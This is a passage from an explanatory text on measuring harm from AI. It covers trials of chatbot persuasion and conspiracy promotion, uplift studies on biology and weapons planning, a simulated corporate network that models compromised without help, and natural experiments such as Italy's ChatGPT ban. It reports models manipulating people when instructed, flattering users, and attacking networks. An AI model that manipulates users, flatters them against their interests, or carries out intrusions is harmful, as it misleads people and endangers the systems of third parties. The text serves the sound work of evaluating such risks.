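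*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes manipulative conversations with 1,035 people and acknowledges that the experiment did not measure whether beliefs stayed changed. In a replication with a second model, the average absolute shift was 15.8. Because this measure counts movement in either direction as positive, random variation raises it. If people's answers shift randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average absolute shift is about 8 points even when the conversation has no effect.

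Real users also talk to AI repeatedly, and the effect of one conversation may not predict the effect of many. In *Talk2AI* (2026), each participant discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same model over four weeks. Comparing the study's four models can show whether some are more persuasive over time, but measuring the total effect of a month of conversations would require a control group that had none.

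### Content that only confirms a belief

Suppose someone is already 95% sure that she doesn't need her medicine, and she is still 95% sure after a chatbot agrees with her. A trial with a neutral control group finds no effect, just as an event study finds none when a lie maintains an inflated price. But if an honest answer would have lowered her certainty to 60%, the chatbot left her 35 points more certain than that answer would have. To measure this difference, the trial needs a third group that receives accurate information.

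Rating scales make the problem worse because they have a maximum. At least half of Lin and colleagues' American participants had put their chance of voting at 100% before the conversation. Among Harris supporters below that mark, the pro-Harris model raised the stated chance by 5.2 points relative to the pro-Trump model. Among those already at 100%, whose answers could not rise, the difference was 0.5 points.

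Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran the trials closest to the three-group design, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against it. In the first trial, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. There was no neutral group because earlier trials had found almost no change in belief in such a group.

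The misleading conversation therefore did 13.6 points of harm compared with silence and 25.7 points compared with an argument for the truth. For fraud, the Second Circuit chose the second comparison because a company that speaks must speak truthfully. The same reasoning seems to apply to a chatbot that answers, but if it could properly have declined, silence is the fairer baseline.

Another trial in the set compared models. GPT-5.2, told to promote the theory, argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in 15.6%, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Under the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points. Because the trial assigned models at random, the 37-point gap estimates the effect of model choice on participants' beliefs. The result under the other model is a useful but-for outcome because that model was a real alternative.

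Accurate information is hard to define. When the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only true arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points. Only 5.9% of its claims in that group were false, but it could still mislead by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. David Rand, who co-wrote several of these studies, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The honest group therefore needs a fair account of the whole question, and somebody has to decide what that account includes, just as judges had trouble deciding what Goldman's truthful substitute would have been.

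None of this tests a case like that of the woman in the example, because the participants were unsure of their theories. The researchers leave the question of whether AI can harden the views of existing believers for later work.

### Corrections that persuade

The equivalent of relying on a corrective disclosure would be to debunk a false belief and treat the drop in belief as a measure of the AI's earlier effect. This fails because a good correction lowers belief wherever the belief came from. In the 2024 trial, the model lowered beliefs by a fifth, although no AI had created them. Later trials extended this kind of correction to much older ideas (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*) and to theories about current events (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large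 language models*).

The 2026 conspiracy trials allow a direct check because the researchers corrected everyone they had misled. They used a second conversation to disclose the deception and rebut the false claims.

| | Rise after the false conversation | Fall after the correction | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 19.2 points | 41% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.4 | 29% |

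In one extreme case, a participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction. The 89-point fall was far larger than the 50-point rise the model had caused.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the damage, since belief in the first trial ended 5.8 points below its starting level. That is true compared with having no conversation at all. However, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, so those who had first heard the false case were still about 6 points higher after the correction. The comparison is rough, because the correction dealt only with specific false claims, while the other group had a full conversation about the theory. Still, it suggests that a correction can bring belief below its starting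 level and leave some of the harm in place.

A corrective disclosure also reaches more people than a debunking conversation, which changes only the mind of the person who has it. The disclosure changes the price for every shareholder, including those who never hear of it. These participants had a debunking conversation within minutes, but most people misled by a chatbot would never have one.

### Warnings and prior knowledge

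The truth-on-the-market defence looks weak when adapted to chatbots. A model's developer might argue that users know chatbots make mistakes and can judge for themselves. In the 2026 British study, however, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

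A warning might work better than general awareness. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a random group received a general warning before talking with a persuasive model. In one experiment, a third group was also told that model's particular motives. As the title indicates, the warning helped. Every group talked with a persuasive model, so the comparison measures how much a warning protects people, which a court would want to know when weighing a disclaimer. It does not measure how much the model persuades people.

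### From belief to action

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured action, the link that follows belief in the chain from output to loss, using eight real petitions and 14,779 British adults. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation. A persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

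The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signatures was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. The researchers warn that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. But these correlations are weak evidence, because with so few conditions the 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8. A fairly strong relationship is still possible.

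Their other findings are more convincing. Arguing from information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the methods. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from those who already did. The second result matters for measuring harm because a model may push people to act on beliefs they already hold, and a questionnaire about beliefs would miss that.

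Persuasion can also change what people believe without clearly changing what they would say in public. In the 2026 conspiracy trials, participants wrote mock social-media posts. When a model argued against a theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When a model argued for it, that share rose by at most 8.8 points, and no increase was statistically significant, although private belief had risen sharply with three of the four models. Participants were apparently more careful about what they would post than about what they believed.

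To measure the effect on donations, the British study gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence. Participants were making a real choice, but only a small sum was at stake.

### Paid participants and ordinary life

The main objection to all these trials is that participants were paid for their attention. Conversations in the British policy experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a political chatbot for that long without being paid. Vargiu and Nai point out that people outside a survey encounter competing messages and can ignore any of them. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew the model would try to persuade them.

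Some of the evidence addresses doubts about these experiments. In the 2025 trials, participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. Effects that last for months are also hard to explain as politeness towards the experimenter. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over humans held in people's first session and was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, although everyone in those subgroups had signed up for paid surveys.

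Earlier field experiments found that human canvassers can durably change political attitudes by talking to people in ordinary life, so conversation can persuade people outside surveys. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petition signing, including field studies of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and found that their own effects were comparable or larger, though they caution that the earlier studies vary a great deal. Field experiments with humans show that such effects are plausible for AI, but they don't measure how many people would finish a conversation with a machine.

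The share of invited people who finish a conversation may matter more than how persuasive the chatbot is. Suppose a campaign invites people to chat and 5% of them finish. If those people respond like paid participants, an effect of 12.9 points averages out to 0.6 points per person invited. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, so the chatbot would have no obvious advantage. A good field experiment would randomise the invitation and later survey everyone invited, whether or not they had chatted. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) takes a step in this direction by using real campaign advertisements as a benchmark. However, its 5,198 participants were also recruited from a survey platform, and the main human comparison was a video, so that comparison mixes the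 effect of AI with the effect of being able to reply.

The objection is strongest for political campaigns, which have to find an audience. It is weaker for the man with bromism, who went to ChatGPT with his own question. People who do this may be easier to persuade than survey participants because they want an answer, or harder because they know the tool. In the 2026 conspiracy trials, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction, and frequent users changed theirs less. Trials that don't instruct the model to persuade are closer to this situation. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 935 registered American voters discussed politics with one of three models that had no such instruction, though the voters still had to complete five exchanges. They divided 100 points between Joe Biden and Trump before and after the conversation.

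### What the laboratories' frameworks say

AI companies publish frameworks that state which abilities they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first version, from 2023, tracked persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories, which do not include persuasion. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that OpenAI no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

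OpenAI explained that it already prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category. The objection has force, because a usage rule limits what customers may do but gives no information about how persuasive the model is. OpenAI also can't tell whether its rule is enough without measuring what happens when someone breaks it.

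Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations, some of them with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where this could reasonably result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. It labels the threshold exploratory and does not quantify the change required. It also introduced lower warning levels for weapons and for misaligned models, but not for manipulation.

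A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. This is a but-for test, and persuasion trials with human persuaders or ordinary web pages as controls could inform it. But when Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do. The but-for world then includes a competitor's chatbot, which makes the measured harm smaller. As with the two merging fires, if three companies release equally manipulative models, each model adds little to the harm the other two would cause anyway, and each company could find its own model acceptable.

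## Experiments on dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments also want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Researchers can't ask volunteers to commit these crimes, so they measure performance on safer tasks, such as doing ordinary laboratory work, writing a plan or attacking a simulated network.

Experiments on dangerous capabilities use two main designs. An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who have only their other tools, so the second group supplies the but-for outcome. A standalone test measures how far the model gets without human help and has no comparison group.

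### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had access to the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

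The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did so, and five without.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Growing cells: everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells: regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The last row shows the only significant difference in the table, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The analysis leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and growing cells was one of four tasks that the researchers tested separately. Correcting for four tests, as in the Halliburton example, would raise the p-value from 0.025 to about 0.10.

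Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. If the steps were independent, this would be almost impossible by chance alone, but the same people go through successive steps, so a small early lead can carry through a whole task. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all the tasks. They estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

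Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. The models also often made mistakes on a task that required choosing the right materials, and novices may not have been able to spot those mistakes.

### Novices at a computer

Models helped much more when the work was entirely digital. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. Only ten people answered the written questions, alternating between having models and not having them, so the effective sample is smaller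 than the number of answers.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using models scored 25%. An uplift trial can therefore underestimate what a person could achieve by handing the task to the model. Testing the model alone can overestimate how well a novice would do with the model's help.

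In an Amazon study, experts graded written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks without knowing which writers had used a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study confirmed material uplift, meaning a statistically significant improvement of meaningful size, only for radiological weapons.

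That study measured uplift in two ways. The first compared plans written from scratch by two groups, one using a model and the other using ordinary internet search, which is a sound comparison if the groups were otherwise alike. The second compared people's first plans, written without a model, with the revisions they made the next day using one. Nobody revised a plan without a model, so any improvement combines the model's effect with that of a second day's work. Measuring a share's reaction to news without subtracting the market's movement has the same flaw.

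### Which earlier studies these replace

Before 2026 the public evidence was thin. Gupta and colleagues describe an exercise in which the research institute RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack using the internet, and randomly gave some of them an AI model as well. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and the plans made with and without them did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.64). *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with ChatGPT o1 that was too small to give statistically significant results. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

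The 153-person trial supersedes the pilot because it tested the same question with stronger models and far more people. Amazon's study is a better guide to written planning than RAND's. But none of these studies settles what current models can do. The models in the laboratory trial were released more than a year before those the UK government tested in November 2026.

The new studies also can't replace one another. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. A rise from 5% to 17% on exam questions and no clear change in laboratory work can both be correct findings.

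### When a trial finds nothing

A non-significant result is poor evidence of safety when the trial had little chance of detecting harm. If a model doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, a one-sided test with 75 people in each group detects the difference only about 31% of the time, about as often as a one-day study of Halliburton's shares would detect a 2% fall. Detecting the doubling 80% of the time would take about 340 people in each group.

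Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people to succeed without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. The tasks were much harder than expected, and the researchers acknowledge that their trial was underpowered.

The confidence interval is more useful here than the p-value. For the three core tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut success by about three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without them. The trial is reassuring if the smallest unacceptable uplift is a tripling of the success rate, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

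Gupta and colleagues sensibly want such thresholds fixed before anyone sees the data. However, their definition of material uplift requires statistical significance, so a small trial is more likely to clear a model than a large one. Requiring trials to rule out an unacceptable uplift would be safer, and it would give developers a reason to recruit more people.

Before releasing its model Beam, the AI company Reflection asked 20 people to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with the help of either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not significant. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats this null result as reassurance and concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

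The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody worked without a model. If Beam and Kimi K3 had both helped people a lot, and equally, the difference between the groups would also have been zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. The rest scored about 10 points between them, so Kimi K3 probably did not help most of them much. The outlier still matters for safety, because one capable attacker may be enough to cause serious harm, but the trial doesn't show whether that user would have done as well without Kimi K3.

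### A simulated company network

A small number of attempts can be convincing when a model succeeds every time. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had no planted way in, unlike an easier range that a model first completed in April. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

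| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. But every attempt was on the same network, so together they provide only one observation for estimating how the model performs across companies with different defences.

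Constantin's headline gave the time of the fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some reports contrasted it with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

The test conditions differed from a real attack in several ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) and Thesis9 describe most of them.

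| Condition | Likely effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Easier than with the public version |
| Automated protection, but no security team responding | Easier |
| A router error gave the models more initial access than intended | Easier |
| One Windows protection switched off, and updates from before September 2026 | Easier, at least against an up-to-date network |
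| No internet access | Probably harder |
| A small network with no cloud services or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |

The lack of a security team in AISI's range may matter most. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evading detection, against 51% for the older model. A real company's staff might therefore catch an attack that succeeded in the range, though an attacker who can try thousands of companies needs only some of them to miss the attack.

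The router error is easier to correct. AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately, which will show how much the result depended on the extra access. Even with that access, the models had no login details.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker or have a human team attempt the range. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, provides a partial but-for outcome. An attacker limited to it under the same conditions would have failed in every run, so the newer models made a large difference by comparison. However, AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. In its April evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, it found that performance kept improving up to the limit of the computing budget.

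### What a model adds to public sources

A developer might reply that everything in its model's output was already on the internet. This argument resembles the truth-on-the-market defence. An uplift trial tests the developer's argument directly, because the control group also has internet access.

The defence that information was already public is weaker for dangerous knowledge than for share prices. The price every investor pays reflects public news, but nothing similar gives a novice the contents of the scientific literature. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the control group could search the web for hours but answered only about 5% of the questions correctly.

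One task in that study shows when the defence might succeed. The researchers gave both groups the scientific paper behind the problem. The control group scored 0.58 and the group with access to models scored 0.53, so the uplift disappeared. This suggests that much of a model's value lies in finding the right source. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

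### Which tools to compare with

Gupta and colleagues define uplift relative to publicly available tools such as ordinary internet search. Hong and colleagues' baseline was internet access without AI, which is becoming rare. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, notes that search engines now include AI, that AI models write some of the pages people find, and that participants can use a chatbot after hours. If control group members secretly use AI, the measured uplift shrinks towards zero. Four of the 76 people in the laboratory trial's control group admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

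Reflection used a rival's model as the baseline. The argument for this is that a developer can control only its own release. If an attacker could get equally good help elsewhere, withholding Beam would prevent no attacks, and comparing Beam with a world without AI would attribute to it harm that would happen anyway. A baseline of current tools also reflects the choices attackers have, while an internet with every trace of AI removed will soon not be a realistic alternative for anyone.

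The argument against using existing models as the baseline is that small increases add up. Suppose each new model makes success 1.2 times as likely as the previous one did, and developers accept any increase below 1.5 times. After eight releases, a success rate of 5% would have risen to about 21%, even though each release passed. A rival's model is also an unreliable baseline, since the rival might later restrict it or improve its safeguards.

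Public information also changes. If websites fill up with clear AI-written explanations, the control group will do better and the measured uplift will fall, even though attacks have become easier.

A good trial would include both baselines. One group would work without AI, another with the best models already available, and a third with the new model. The difference between the second and third groups estimates the effect of the release, while the difference between the first and third estimates the total effect of AI. This design needs 50% more people than a trial with two groups of the same size, which is a real drawback because the laboratory trial was already too small. But without the AI-free group, nobody would notice small effects from successive releases adding up.

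### Whether the task is the harm

Safety tests need a version of the mismatch test from the Goldman Sachs case, to check whether the task they measure matches the harm people fear.

The laboratory trial only partly matches the conditions a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a store of materials, and they did each task separately. A real attacker would have to acquire the equipment, combine all the steps and avoid the police. If those obstacles stop most people, success in the trial would overstate the danger. Failure could understate it, because attackers may have more time than the trial's eight weeks, or more experience or patience than its paid volunteers.

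Written tests give less direct evidence about real-world harm. In Amazon's study, experts estimated each plan's chance of causing mass casualties, but no one tried to carry out the plans. A model can help someone write a better plan even if that person could never carry it out.

Experiments are more realistic for cyberattacks, because breaking into a simulated network takes much the same skills as breaking into a real one, and neither requires manual dexterity. But in AISI's tests, the models only had to gain control of certain systems. They did not have to do any damage or keep their access while someone tried to remove them.

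How well a test matches a harm also depends on how broadly one describes the harm, as it did for Zillow and Enovix. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or carry out new attack strategies "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating. The results fit the second condition well, but they don't show that a model meets the first, because they come from a single simulated network.

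People can also disagree about what "hardened" means. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI calls Zero Energy a network with strong security, and the same model broke into it in every completed run. These findings are compatible if Irregular's targets had stronger protection. A threshold that uses the word needs an agreed list of defences, so that developers can't decide after a test whether the target counted as hardened.

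### The attributable fraction

Suppose 1,000 novices attempt a task. Without a model, 50 succeed. With a model, 100 do. The attributable fraction is the share of the successes with the model that would not have happened without it:

(100 − 50)/100 = 1/2

If a model multiplies the success rate by *k*, the fraction of successes attributable to the model is (*k* − 1)/*k*, as in the earlier calculation about epilepsy. This fraction describes the whole group, and nobody can tell which 50 people needed the model.

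The fraction is about 30% for the laboratory trial's combined estimate of 1.4. It is 62% at the upper end of the range and negative at the lower end, which would mean that models prevented successes. The fraction is about 71% for the rise from 5% to 17% on computer tasks. Each figure applies only to the tasks in its own study.

A large attributable fraction doesn't necessarily mean a large danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that states and well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms. If a model raises an expert team's chance of success from 50% to 60%, the attributable fraction is only 17%, but the team would succeed 100 more times per 1,000 attempts, twice the increase in the novice example.

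The fraction is also misleading when an attack has several causes. Suppose an attacker needs both a workable plan and materials. A model raises the chance of a workable plan from 5% to 10%, and a careless supplier raises the chance of getting materials from 20% to 40%. If the two steps are independent, these invented figures give the following results.

| Help available | Chance of success | Successes in 2,500 attempts |
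|---|---|---|
| Model and careless supplier | 4% | 100 |
| Model only | 2% | 50 |
| Careless supplier only | 2% | 50 |
| Neither | 1% | 25 |

Removing the model prevents 50 of the 100 attacks, and so does removing the careless supplier. Their attributable fractions add up to 100%, although 25 attacks would have happened without either. If every attack needed both the model and the supplier to succeed, each would have an attributable fraction of 100%, and adding the two would count the loss twice.

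When economists disaggregate a share price fall, they aim for parts that add up to the whole. Attributable fractions can add up to more than the whole, so they are a poor way to divide damages among those responsible. They are still useful for deciding what to fix, because each one estimates how many attacks a single change would prevent.

### Harms without a price history

An event study of Halliburton's stock could compare each announcement with 593 ordinary days. Researchers have no comparable record for the worst harms from AI, because no catastrophe has yet produced data on outcomes. They can measure whether novices complete a task, but not how often completing it leads to mass deaths.

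Waiting for such a record would be slow as well as reckless. Suppose the ordinary risk of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 a year, and a model may have doubled it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% at the ordinary risk and 98% at the doubled risk. If someone initially thought the two equally likely, ten years without a catastrophe would lower their estimate of the chance that the risk had doubled only from 50% to 49.7%.

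Averages are also less useful here. The average reaction is what matters for a share price, but a catastrophe might need only one attacker, who could be far more capable than the average trial participant. Hong and colleagues found no subgroup that clearly benefited more from models, but there were so few successes that they could check this only for the cell-growing task.

Researchers therefore have to use judgement to link performance on the task to the risk of a catastrophe. In Amazon's study, for example, experts estimated each plan's chance of causing mass casualties. Nobody can check those estimates against an outcome, whereas an economist can check a predicted share return against that day's closing price.

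## Observing the effects of deployed AI systems

Ordinary harms leave plenty of data once people are using an AI system, while catastrophes have left none. Banks record fraud losses, poison centres log calls and platforms count abuse reports. Researchers can run an event study on any of these.

### Event studies without a share price

Suppose a platform normally receives 400 reports of impersonation scams a week. A company releases a voice-cloning model, and the next week the platform receives 460. The abnormal count is the excess over the normal count, or 60. If reports arrive independently, the standard deviation of the weekly count is about the square root of its expected value, which is 20 here. The rise is therefore three standard deviations and very unlikely to be due to chance.

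Real reports come in clusters, because one scammer may target hundreds of people. If past weekly counts have a standard deviation of 40, a rise of 60 or more would happen by chance in about 7% of weeks. Ranking the week against past weeks, as in the percentile test for Halliburton, avoids assuming a particular distribution.

Traders compete to react to news within minutes, but a fraud victim may not notice the loss until the next bank statement, and the man with bromism took three months to fall ill. The event window therefore has to be long, so it includes more noise and unrelated events.

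Each kind of record also has its own confounders. The number of abuse reports depends on how often people report harm as well as how often it occurs, so press coverage of voice cloning could raise the count even if the number of scams stayed the same. A few very large cases can dominate fraud losses. Someone who searches for "bromide side effects" may be ill or may have just read about the man who became ill. Posts show what people are willing to publish, and in the conspiracy trials this changed less than their beliefs did. Poll answers are closer to belief, but a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and pollsters rarely repeat a question often enough to show when opinion changed.

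### Adding a comparison group

An economist studying how an event affected Halliburton's share price could use the share prices of similar companies to predict how it would have moved without the event. For other outcomes, the usual comparison is a group that the event did not affect. A difference-in-differences design estimates the event's effect by subtracting that group's change from the affected group's change.

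Suppose one country bans a chatbot, and its weekly fraud reports fall from 1,000 to 900. In a neighbouring country without a ban, they fall from 800 to 760 over the same period. The estimated effect is

(900 − 1,000) − (760 − 800) = −60

The method assumes that without the ban, reports in the two countries would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the countries followed the same trend before the ban, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. Researchers also have to choose whether to compare counts or percentages. In percentages, the falls are 10% and 5%, so the effect is 5% of 1,000, or 50 reports instead of 60.

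Subtracting the neighbouring country's change from the affected country's is like subtracting the market's return from a share's return with beta set to 1. Synthetic control, a more refined method, compares the affected country with a weighted mix of several others, using the weights that best reproduce the affected country's history. This resembles the regression that predicted Halliburton's return from three indexes.

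Even data on 10,000 Italians during a ban describe only one ban in one country, and a national strike in the same week would affect all of them. One check is to pretend that the ban happened in each of the other countries and rank Italy's result among theirs. With 20 other countries, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 5%.

### Dated events in AI

AI provides several kinds of events with a known date.

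| Event | Possible comparison group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | People who cannot use it yet | Use spreads slowly, and early users differ from late ones |
| Outage | Users of other chatbots | It lasts hours, and people wait or switch |
| National ban | Neighbouring countries | It affects one country, and people get round it |
| Change to a safeguard | Users who get the change later | Companies often change it for everyone at once |

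Bans and outages remove a chatbot's good advice along with the bad, so they can only show the net effect of access. Outages are also too short to reveal slow harms. The man with bromism, for example, would have kept taking bromide through a three-hour ChatGPT outage.

A change to a safeguard is more informative about harm because the model stays available, so researchers can compare the same model with and without the safeguard. This is often the but-for comparison that matters in a lawsuit.

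A 2025 change to ChatGPT illustrates the difference between measuring use and measuring harm. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot excessively flattering, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had first tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such a test can randomly assign users of a real product, which persuasion trials do not do. But this test measured whether users liked the answers, and people may like an answer that encourages them to stop taking their medicine. The withdrawal was a poor natural experiment because the episode was short and most users got the update at about the same time.

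### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best-studied event is Italy's ban on ChatGPT over data privacy on 31 March 2023, which led OpenAI to block Italian users until 28 April. Researchers have used the ban mainly to study programmers, whose work on the code-sharing site GitHub is timestamped and often linked to a location.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared weekly activity in Italy with that in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. It estimated that access to ChatGPT raised programmers' output by 6.4%.

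The difference between these figures may come mostly from the event window. The ban covered about 18 Italian working days, so a 50% fall on two of them averages out to about 6% over the whole period.

The results for beginners are harder to reconcile. *Beyond Code* found that they produced more with access to ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more after losing access. The papers may define output and experience differently, or one result may reflect something other than the ban, such as public holidays. Italy and France take Easter Monday off, while Portugal takes Good Friday, and Italy and Portugal, but not France, have a holiday on 25 April. *Beyond Code* also warns that differences between the countries' users could bias its estimates.

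Many Italians also got around the ban. The 2024 study used synthetic control to estimate the ban's effect on interest in virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's country. Over the first working week, the VPN share of Google searches was 20.6 percentage points higher than it would have been without the ban. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose on the first working day.

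Such evasion shrinks the measured effect. If half the users kept their access and the ban didn't otherwise affect them, an average fall of 6% implies a fall of 12% among those who lost access. Evasion can also contaminate the comparison group if researchers locate people by their internet connection, because an Italian using a VPN may appear to be in France. GitHub users state their own location, which avoids this problem.

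All three studies measure a benefit of using ChatGPT, not a harm. Researchers could apply the same design to poison-centre calls or fraud reports, but it would probably have failed to detect harm in 2023. Suppose Italy had 100 reports of some harm each working day, and ChatGPT caused 2% of them. Over 18 days, a perfectly effective ban would prevent 36 of 1,800 reports, while the count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of at least 42. A one-sided test would have 80% power only if ChatGPT caused about 6% of the reports, and noise in the comparison countries would raise that figure.

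### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, prices reflect beliefs about events rather than a company's value. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a candidate wins an election, so a price of 62 cents implies a probability of roughly 62%. If a faked video of the candidate appeared, an economist could run an event study on the contract's price.

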